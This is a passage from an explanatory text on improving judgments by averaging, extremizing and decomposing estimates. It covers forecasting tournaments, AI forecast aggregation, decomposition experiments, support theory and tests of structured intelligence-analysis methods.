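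The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 0.70 means odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Each analyst's evidence has multiplied the odds by 2.33, so if the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2.33², or 5.44. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.84.

Squaring the odds is the same as doubling their logarithm, the log-odds. *Extremizing* applies this adjustment to an average p by multiplying its log-odds by some factor a:

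extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

A factor of 1 changes nothing, and larger factors push the probability further from one half. In the example, the right factor is 2 because there are two independent pieces of evidence. If both analysts had heard the same news, it would have been 1. With ten analysts and ten independent pieces of evidence, the right factor would be 10, and the combined forecast would be nearly certain. Real forecasters share some of their evidence, so the right factor is usually between 1 and the number of forecasters.

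Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, add that random error biases the average because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. If the evidence justifies 0.95, error can lower a forecaster's answer a long way but raise it only slightly, so the average of many such answers is too low. Extremizing partly corrects this as well. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities also helps, since log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

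Sharpening an average forecast, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1, makes it less accurate when the forecasters share their evidence or are already overconfident. Suppose a panel's forecasts of 0.70 come true 70% of the time, and an analyst changes them to 0.84. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The change would worsen the expected score from 0.21 to about 0.23. Not sharpening also carries a risk, because leaving a forecast at 0.70 when it should be 0.84 worsens the expected score by the same amount.

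Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. If an event happens in 5% of similar cases, and two analysts with independent evidence each raise the probability to 20%, the combined forecast should be higher than 20%. The starting odds are 1 to 19, and each analyst's evidence multiplies them by 4.75, which brings the odds to about 1.19 and the probability to 54%. But doubling the log-odds of 20% gives 6%, barely above the starting probability, because it moves the forecast away from 50% when it should move it away from 5%.

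Analysts usually choose the extremizing factor that would have worked best on past questions, so the method is partly fitted to outcomes, although it estimates only one number. When no outcomes are available, they have to borrow a factor from other questions and hope that those forecasters shared about as much evidence as the present ones do.

### The IARPA forecasting tournament

The largest test of these methods was a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited volunteers to forecast world events, such as whether a leader would lose power before a certain date. The volunteers could update their probabilities as the news changed, and each team sent IARPA a combined forecast for every open question each day. IARPA compared the accuracy of these combined forecasts with that of the simple average of a separate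 control group's forecasts.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won IARPA's forecasting tournament. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that the project's combined forecasts beat the control group's by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and that IARPA then dropped the other teams.

The project's aggregation rule gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better records, then extremized the result. Suppose three forecasters say 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, and the rule gives them weights of 3, 2 and 1 because the first has the best record and the last has not updated for a month. The weighted average is 0.72, against a simple average of 0.67. Extremizing with a factor of 2 raises the forecast to 0.86. The Brier score is then 0.02 instead of 0.11 for the simple average if the event happens, but 0.75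 instead of 0.44 if it doesn't, so the rule improves on the simple average only if the forecasters are right often enough.

The project's greater accuracy than the control group doesn't show how much this rule contributed, because the project also trained some of its volunteers in probability, put some into teams and selected the best for special groups. All of this could have improved the forecasts before anyone combined them. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports a more direct test, with data from more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters either to state probabilities or to trade in a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the forecast. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But when the researchers applied the three steps to the same forecasters'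 probabilities, the combined forecasts from people who had worked in teams were more accurate than the market.

The tournament also gave evidence on whether skill lasts. After each year, the project named the top 2% or so of its volunteers *superforecasters* and put them to work together. According to Tetlock and Gardner, the first group averaged a Brier score of 0.25 in its first year, and the other volunteers averaged 0.37. These scores count both possible outcomes, so they run from 0 (best) to 2, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. The first-year gap exaggerates the difference in skill, because the project chose the superforecasters for those scores and some of them had been lucky. But about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which would be almost impossible if luck explained most of their success. Their later advantage may have come partly from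 their new teammates.

Forecasting of this kind suits weighting and extremizing unusually well because the questions had clear answers, most answers arrived within months, and the volunteers answered enough questions to build up a record. A panel estimating the risk of something that has never happened has none of these advantages. It can still average its forecasts, but it has little basis for deciding whom to trust more or how far to sharpen the average.

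### Averaging AI forecasts

AI models can supply many forecasts for little money, but the error formula applies to them too. If half the variance in one model's errors is common to all its answers to the same question, then r = 0.5, and averaging even an unlimited number of its answers only halves the variance. Using different models helps to the extent that their mistakes differ, and models with similar training may make many of the same mistakes.

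In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions. They detected no difference in accuracy between the combined forecasts and those of a crowd of 925 people, but 31 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The models also shared a bias toward "yes", giving probabilities above 50% on average even though the questions resolved "yes" and "no" almost equally often.

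Schoenegger and colleagues also showed two of the models the human crowd's median forecast and let them revise their answers. This improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still, so the models had given the human median the wrong weight.

Averaging a forecast with a less accurate one can improve it if their errors differ enough. Suppose that a human crowd's forecasts of some quantity have an error variance of 100, an AI system's have 144, and neither is biased. A simple average of the two has a lower error variance than the crowd alone if the correlation between their errors is below 0.65. At a correlation of 0.5 the average has a variance of 91, and at 0.9 it has a variance of 115.

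*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes an AI system that matched superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The system searches the news, produces several forecasts of the same event, reconciles them and then applies a statistical correction because the models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, it was less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price gave better results than the price alone. Its forecasts therefore contained information that the price did not fully reflect.

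## Breaking one judgment into smaller ones

People can sometimes estimate the parts of a quantity better than the whole, so even a single judge can benefit from decomposing an estimate. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea how many copies it would sell in a year, but they would reject a figure below 1,000 or above 100 million. They could use this partial knowledge by estimating the number of households in the country, the share that keep exotic animals and the number of copies each of those households would buy in a year, then multiplying the three.

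### How errors multiply

Multiplication compounds errors in the same direction. If someone overestimates two factors by 20% each, the product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Logarithms make such errors easier to follow because they turn multiplication into addition. The log error of an estimate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true value. The log error of a product is the sum of the log errors of its factors.

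Suppose direct guesses have a typical log error of 1.0, so they are too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7. A judge instead splits the quantity into three parts that are multiplied together, and estimates each with a typical log error of 0.5, or a factor of about 1.6. If the three errors are independent, their variances add up to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the product has a typical log error of √0.75, or about 0.87. Decomposition therefore reduces the typical error, but only from a factor of 2.7 to 2.4.

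If the errors correlate 0.5 with one another, each of the three pairs of factors adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25 to the variance. The total is then 1.5 and the typical error about 1.22, or a factor of 3.4. Decomposition now loses, even though the judge still estimates every factor much better than the whole. For k factors, each with a typical log error of s, and a correlation of r between any two errors, the general formula is:

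typical log error of the product = s·√(k·(1 + (k − 1)·r))

In the example, the two methods are equally accurate when r is about 0.17, which is not a high correlation for guesses by the same person. With more factors, each guess must also be more accurate to beat the direct guess. If the errors are independent, the typical error for each factor must be below 58% of the direct guess's error when there are three factors, and below 32% when there are ten.

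Multiplying estimates of separate factors is riskier than averaging judges, because each factor contributes its full error to the product. Averaging divides the summed errors by the number of judges, so the average is no worse than a typical judge even when their errors are strongly correlated.

Errors combine differently when the smaller estimates are added or divided. If a company's sales are spread evenly over four regions, and the estimate for each region is typically off by 50%, the total is typically off by only 25% when the errors are independent. In division, correlated errors can cancel. Someone who estimates the number of families in a country by dividing its population by the average family size, and overestimates both by 20%, gets exactly the right answer.

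### Polaroid film, tobacco and postcards

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested the method on 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The only earlier evidence they found was Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, which used known survival times to set the weights for combining judgments, whereas nobody in their own experiment had outcomes to learn from.

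The researchers randomly gave each student either direct questions or the same questions broken into parts. One direct question asked how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. The version in parts asked for the population, the average family size, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs used per owner and the percentage of the film that was colour. The researchers wrote the parts before they knew the answers, and chose ones that people had fairly good general information about.

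They measured accuracy with an error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1, and guesses of 2 and 50 both score 5 when the truth is 10. The table gives the median ratio in the two groups that answered all five questions.

| Question | True value | Group 2, direct | Group 2, in parts | Group 3, direct | Group 3, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
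| US families | 57 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| High school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 10.2 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 18.0 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831.3 | 147.8 | 351.0 | 184.7 |

Decomposition gave the smaller median error in 11 of 13 comparisons, and nine of those differences were statistically significant. These counts include a further group that answered three of the questions. Decomposition was especially good at preventing very large errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

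The size of the gain is much less certain, because only about 25 students answered each version in each group. For direct answers about tobacco, the median error ratio was 103 in one group, 18 in another and 9 in the third. Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that decomposition helps most when people know least. But they measured the gain by subtracting one error ratio from the other, which makes any improvement on a very wrong answer look large. Dividing the ratios shows the same trend less consistently. In group 2, decomposition made the typical answer 5.6 times as accurate for the postcards and no more accurate for the families.

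The students received ready-made decompositions, but people facing real problems usually have to create their own. In an additional test, 11 students who split two problems themselves did slightly worse than 11 who were given the parts, although chance could explain the difference. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, found that people could learn to build complete and useful decompositions to check a number that someone else had given them. But a mistaken fact in one step could seriously bias the result.

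### Which quantities benefit

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) tried 16 similar problems, such as the value of imported cars sold in the United States in a year, and again found that decomposition improved accuracy overall. MacGregor and Armstrong later reanalysed the 1988 data and found that decomposition helped on some kinds of problem and hurt on others. On six problems with true values above ten million and direct answers that varied widely from person to person, it reduced the typical error ratio from 99 to 3. The ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.3 on five problems with smaller values and more agreement, such as the numbers of physicians and marriages.

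The ratio of 99 comes from a part of the reanalysis in which MacGregor and Armstrong combined everyone's answers to each question with a geometric mean before comparing the result with the truth. This averaging had already removed much of the noise, so the participants shared most of the remaining error. Averaging additional direct guesses cannot reduce shared error, but decomposition can if people who misjudge the whole in the same direction have reasonable ideas about the parts.

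MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to guess too low when the true number is enormous, because they have little feeling for such numbers and choose a smaller one that sounds more reasonable. Researchers can have the same difficulty. The 1975 paper originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the error.

To test the idea on new data, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's student newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or decomposed questions. The table shows the geometric means of the error ratios.

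| Quantity | True value | Direct | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
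| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition did better on five of the six large quantities and worse on three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement on the large quantities as roughly twentyfold, but they too subtracted the ratios. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about four times for the large quantities, while the median small quantity became about 1.5 times less accurate. Only the gains for the coin, the area, the car accidents and the wheat, and the loss for the Argentine immigrants, were statistically significant. The figure of 1.9 for car accidents conflicts with the published spread of those estimates, which implies an error ratio of at least 2.7, though that would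 still be far better than 93.

The answers about car accidents and Argentine immigrants show how decomposition can remove a shared error or create one. About three-quarters of the direct guesses about accidents were below 1.5 million. The true number was 24.1 million, and splitting the question corrected most of this underestimate. The middle half of the direct guesses about immigrants ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, not far from the true number of 2,800 a year. The middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from about 4,000 to 550,000, so at least three-quarters of them were too high. That calculation began with the US population, so participants had to arrive at a fraction of about one in 90,000 to get the right answer. Few people have any feeling for a fraction that small, though they could roughly guess the number of immigrants directly.

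Even where it helped, the method seldom produced a precise answer. Across all ten problems, 10.9% of the direct estimates and 9.0% of the decomposed ones came within 10% of the truth. Both groups were overconfident, expecting 38.9% and 32.6% of their answers to be that close.

MacGregor and Armstrong advise testing a question on about 20 people before deciding whether to split it. They consider decomposition worth trying if people are very unsure of the answer and the higher guesses reach seven digits, but only if the parts and the recombined estimate vary less from person to person than the direct guesses do. One weakness of this advice is the seven-digit threshold, which they lowered from eight after reanalysing the earlier studies. The number of digits also depends on the unit, since the distance from New York to San Francisco is a large number only in inches. Another weakness is that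 people can agree because they all make the same mistake. In a 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor recommended the method only where people can estimate the parts more accurately or precisely than the whole. He also suggested using several judges and several decompositions to gain the benefits of averaging.

Probabilities can be split in a similar way. To estimate the chance that a flight will be late, a traveller might put the chance of a storm at 30%, the chance of a delay in a storm at 80% and the chance of a delay otherwise at 20%. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which business students answered 32 general knowledge questions either in this form or directly. The decomposed answers were more accurate and varied less when the students repeated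 the questionnaire. Taking a weighted average of the two chances of a delay cancels some of their noise, but an error in the chance of a storm offsets part of that gain. If each of the three estimates is typically off by 10 percentage points, and the errors are independent, the result is still typically off by 9.7 points. Direct answers in the experiments also tended to be too extreme, and part of the improvement came from combining the parts, which made the answers more moderate.

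### Causes missing from the list

A decomposition can also fail by leaving out a part. Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to list the ways a system can break down, with a branch for each type of cause. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) asked people to imagine 100 cases in which a car would not start and to divide them among the branches of a fault tree. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for all other problems.

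People who saw the full tree assigned about 8 of the 100 cases to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had assigned 39 cases. Those cases belonged under "all other problems" in the shorter tree, so the second group should have put about 47 there, but it put only 14. Most of the missing cases went to the remaining branches. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43.

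Experienced mechanics made the same mistake to a lesser degree. They assigned about 22 cases to "all other problems", while the answers of colleagues who saw the full tree implied 44. In later experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

Some participants may reasonably have assumed that the tree included all the important causes. That would make their answers more understandable, but anyone who relied on the tree would still be misled. Averaging more people's answers doesn't help, because everyone who uses the same incomplete tree is missing the same branches. The same problem can arise in analysis of competing hypotheses, a method in which intelligence analysts compare the evidence with a fixed list of explanations.

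Multiplying the chances of a series of steps gives too low an estimate if the outcome can also be reached by other routes. Suppose someone estimates the chance that intelligent life will arise on a planet by listing ten steps and giving each an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The product is 11%, and with twenty such steps it would be about 1%. But evolution might also reach intelligence by routes that the list leaves out. Listing the steps in more detail makes the estimate look more careful but doesn't account for those routes.

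### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Even with a complete list, people's answers can depend on how finely it divides the possibilities. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that a more detailed description usually seems more likely. In one experiment, Stanford students put the chance that a randomly chosen American death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%.

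Splitting a category into smaller ones can make the estimated total more accurate or less accurate. More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so splitting that category brought its total closer to the truth, but splitting the unnatural causes moved their total further away.

Tversky and Koehler's theory gives every description A a level of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. When a person judges A against an alternative B:

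judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A broad description such as "an accident" has no more support than its parts have in total, and usually has less, because people overlook some of the parts or give them little attention. Suppose there are four possibilities, each with a support of 1. A person who judges one of them against "something else" should give that alternative a support of 3, the total for the other three, but gives it only 1.5. The judged probability is then 1/2.5, or 40%, when it should be 25%. If people do this for each possibility, the four probabilities add up to 160%.

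Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found a total of that size among experienced doctors. They described a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack to 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University, and asked each of them for the probability of one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
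| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these had to happen, so the total should have been 100%. To test whether the excess arose because people overestimate whatever a question asks about, Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to medical students in Toronto but offered only two outcomes. One group put the patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78% on average, and another put his chance of dying there at 21%, for a total of 99%. Support theory predicts a total of about 100% here because, with only two outcomes, the alternative is as specific as the outcome in the question.

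The way a list divides the possibilities can also affect a diagnosis. Redelmeier and colleagues told 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half had the same information about the patient, but their list also named appendicitis and two other conditions. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

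In both versions of this task, the doctors knew that their answers had to add up to 100%. Requiring that total therefore does not remove the effect. For example, if two causes each have a support of 1, each should get 50%. If someone divides one cause into two parts, each with a support of 0.75, that cause has a total support of 1.5 and gets 60% after rescaling. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, which makes the list fairer but doesn't settle which level is best.

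A further experiment suggests that better evidence does not necessarily improve these judgments. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, asked 115 people for the probability that a social science student was studying each of four subjects, based on one course the student had taken. Only seven gave probabilities whose total averaged 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was typical of the social sciences, such as statistics, than when it was unusual, such as modern physics. A course that fitted all four subjects made each seem more likely, although it did little to distinguish between them.

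Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found exceptions in which the parts added up to less than 100%. One group judged the probability that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and another judged the reverse. Both gave low probabilities, perhaps because neither could think of much evidence for its statement. Wisniewski and colleagues found that mentioning untypical examples of a category could make the whole category seem less likely. So someone who combines separately judged probabilities can't assume that they are all too high and apply a standard correction.

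### Judging people one quality at a time

Employers use decomposition when they score candidates on several qualities before reaching an overall verdict. Their main concern is the *halo effect*, in which a general impression of a person influences the rating of every quality. A candidate who makes a good joke at the start may get higher marks for reliability and technical skill. The errors in those ratings are correlated, so combining the ratings removes less of the error. By the earlier formula for averages, if the errors in six ratings have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, their average has 67% of the error variance of a single rating. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers this to 33%.

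Daniel Kahneman designed an interview on this principle for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers asked factual questions about one of six traits and scored it before moving to the next. After scoring all six, they closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave an overall score. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman recalls that the sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than earlier interviewers' general impressions had, and that the final intuitive score did about as well as the sum. In the much larger study of Israeli conscripts by Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman, however, a mechanical combination of the ratings beat the interviewers' overall judgment.

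Across many studies, structured interviews have predicted job performance better than unstructured ones. In *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (1994), McDaniel and colleagues estimated that ratings from structured interviews correlated .44 with job performance, against .33 for unstructured ones. Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, used more cautious statistical corrections and put the figures at .42 and .19. But structured interviews usually differ from unstructured ones in several ways at once. Every candidate answers the same questions, the questions concern the job, and interviewers mark the answers on a set scale. These comparisons therefore cannot show how much of the gain comes from rating each quality separately.

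Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) extended the idea to company strategy in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. Under their *mediating assessments protocol*, a board considering an acquisition first lists the few qualities the decision depends on, such as the target's finances and technology. Different people then use facts to assess each quality, as independently as possible, and often rate it by comparison with similar companies. The directors discuss the ratings one at a time and debate the decision itself only after they have finished.

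The protocol as a whole is a proposal, which Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony based on the evidence from interviews rather than on a trial comparing boards that used it with boards that did not. They leave the final decision to the directors, who consider the ratings but do not calculate the decision from them. That is reasonable when a decision has unusual features that no formula would cover, but it is the step at which Yu and Kuncel's psychologists did worse than fixed random weights in most of the comparisons. A board could record the sum of the ratings next to its own verdict and see which predicted better, but few boards make enough acquisitions to find out. The protocol also depends on the initial list of qualities. If the directors forget to ask whether the target's key engineers will stay, the fault-tree experiments suggest that they may not notice the gap when they decide.

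## Tests of structured methods in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies use a method comparable to Kahneman's protocol for company boards, and psychologists have tested it on working analysts. An analyst may have to judge whether a government is building a nuclear weapon, or whether the troops near a border will cross it. Each case is different, the evidence is incomplete, and some of it may be deliberately false. Part of the argument for invading Iraq in 2003 relied on an informant code-named Curveball, who made up a story about working on biological weapons. Analysts may wait a long time to learn whether they were right, and agencies seldom track how often they are.

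After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken reports on Iraqi weapons, a 2004 US law required analysts to use "structured analytic techniques", and other Western countries made similar reforms. Agencies adopted most of the techniques with little testing because they looked sensible.

### The record of a Canadian unit

One Canadian government intelligence unit did track the accuracy of its forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 of its analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, but the finished reports left these probabilities out. Specialists from outside the unit judged whether each event had happened.

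The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074 on the 0-to-1 version of the scale. Giving every event a probability equal to the overall share of events that occurred would have scored 0.24. The forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, while the best forecasters in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts explained about 20%. But the two groups answered different questions, and the analysts chose what to forecast. In one published example, the analysts judged it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months, a prediction that is usually correct.

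Mandel and Barnes later examined 2,013 more forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018). They again found good accuracy and no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for it.

The first study left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear, and about a sixth of all the forecasts because words such as "could" were too vague to translate into numbers. Adding the first group back raised the average score only to 0.090, and adding the second raised it to 0.097. These small increases are less reassuring than they seem, because Mandel and Barnes coded an unknown outcome as one half and a vague forecast as 50%, so neither could score worse than 0.25.

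A manager reviewed each forecast, and the analyst usually consulted other experts, so the record reflects an informal group process rather than individuals working alone.

The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes corrected for it by extremizing the forecasts, or moving them toward 0% or 100%, with a factor of 2.2. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler rule used only the nine probabilities on the unit's own scale, changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, and reduced the gap to 4.6 points. However, Mandel and Barnes chose the factor using the same forecasts they tested it on, and the analysts' caution might change with new staff or new topics. The simpler rule also turns "almost certain" into certain, which allows no chance of error. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their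 own forecasts before copying the correction. They add that policymakers who already allow for the analysts' caution would correct for it twice.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, an analyst at the CIA, developed *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and then looking for support. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, describe a version with eight steps:

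1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rate every pairing from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least inconsistent evidence is the most likely.
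6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. List future events that would support or undermine it.

Suppose an army is gathering near a border, and an analyst wants to know whether it is preparing an exercise or an attack. The last two columns give the probability of seeing each item of evidence under each hypothesis.

| Evidence | Rating for exercise | Rating for attack | Probability if exercise | Probability if attack |
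|---|---|---|---|---|
| The army is stocking blood supplies | −2 | 2 | 10% | 90% |
| The government announced an exercise months ago | 2 | −1 | 90% | 30% |
| Informant 1 says the troops will soon go home | 1 | −1 | 80% | 40% |
| Informant 2 says the same | 1 | −1 | 80% | 40% |
| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | −3 | | |

ACH favours the exercise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, can give a different answer. It starts with the odds of an attack before the evidence and multiplies them by a ratio for each independent item. Each ratio is the probability of the item if there will be an attack divided by its probability if there will be an exercise. Suppose the odds start at even and both informants are repeating what the same officer told them, so their reports count as one item. The ratios are then 9, 1/3 and 1/2, which makes the final odds 1.5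 to 1 and the probability of an attack 60%.

If the analyst counted the informants separately, Bayes' rule would give only 43%. ACH has no step for spotting such overlaps. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. They did so more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious.

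ACH also ignores how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. If only half of attacking armies stocked blood, the analyst might change the rating of 2 to 0. The totals would stay the same, even though the probability of an attack would fall from 60% to 45%. Mandel and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a hypothesis with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 ranks below one with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. They suggest that the rule may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal law but never prove it. Few single facts could rule out an attack the way one black swan refutes "all swans are white".

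ACH also leaves out base rates. If nine in ten such build-ups had turned out to be exercises, the probability of an attack would start at 10%, and the same evidence would raise it only to 14%.

Adding up scores can give the right answer, because the logarithms of the likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule can be added. A matrix of those logarithms would work if it included the starting odds, kept the positive scores and counted each source once.

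### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of about 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to learn ACH and use it on a problem. The other half worked on the same problem in any way they liked and took the training afterwards.

The problem concerned a captured man from an invented region with four tribes. Acanda made up 5% of the population, Bango 20%, Conda 30% and Dengo 45%. The analysts learned twelve facts about the man and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. For example, he was under 40, as were 90% of Conda but 10% of Acanda. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Bayes' rule gives answers of 8% for Acanda, 15% for Bango, 46% for Conda and 31% for Dengo, assuming that the characteristics were independent within each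 tribe.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, later coded the same analysts' written work. The table combines the two papers, which report the same experiment.

| Measure | Used ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the four probabilities | .26 | .21 |
| Total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
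| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Conclusion matched the analyst's own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | .68 | .17 |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that ACH made the analysts less accurate. But the 95% interval runs from .02 in favour of ACH to .11 against it, which makes a substantial benefit on this task unlikely. ACH helped analysts see which facts were useful, but they did not use that insight to produce better probabilities. In both groups, the four probabilities added up to far more than 100%, as support theory predicts for a detailed list of possibilities.

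Many of the analysts using ACH did not follow it. Only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence to choose a tribe, while 19 also counted evidence in favour. Only one applied the rating scale consistently.

Following the rules more closely might not have helped. Suppose an analyst rates a characteristic as highly inconsistent when only 10% of a tribe share it with the man, inconsistent at 25%, and neutral or better at 40% or more. All four tribes then score −7 before the analyst removes any evidence. Removing some evidence would break the tie, but the method gives little guidance on what to remove. Ties also appeared in 20 of the 25 actual rankings from analysts who used ACH.

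Ignoring base rates was especially harmful on this task. A person who weighed all twelve facts perfectly but forgot the sizes of the tribes would have put Acanda first, at 36%, although it was the least likely of the four. The same mistake would do little harm on a problem where the hypotheses start out about equally likely. Fifty people answered this one question, so the result is much better evidence of how analysts handled this set of facts than of how they handle problems in general.

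### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried improving the answers after the analysts had finished. They first *coherentized* each person's probabilities, changing them as little as possible to make them obey the rules of probability. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. Subtracting 5 points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, the closest set that adds up to 100%.

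This correction reduces the squared error whichever tribe is right. If Acanda is right, for example, the squared errors total 0.98 (0.64 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09) before the correction and 0.97 after it. The reduction would be the same if any other tribe were right, because it equals the square of the excess, 0.2², divided by the number of tribes. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (2022) describes the general theorem that for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, some set that obeys them is more accurate whatever happens. Larger violations allow larger gains. With a total of 166%, about the average for these analysts, the reduction would be about 0.11, as long as the correction didn't push any probability below zero.

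The researchers then averaged the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts. The table compares the results with several benchmarks. One of these, the flat 25%, is a simple calculation from the correct answers.

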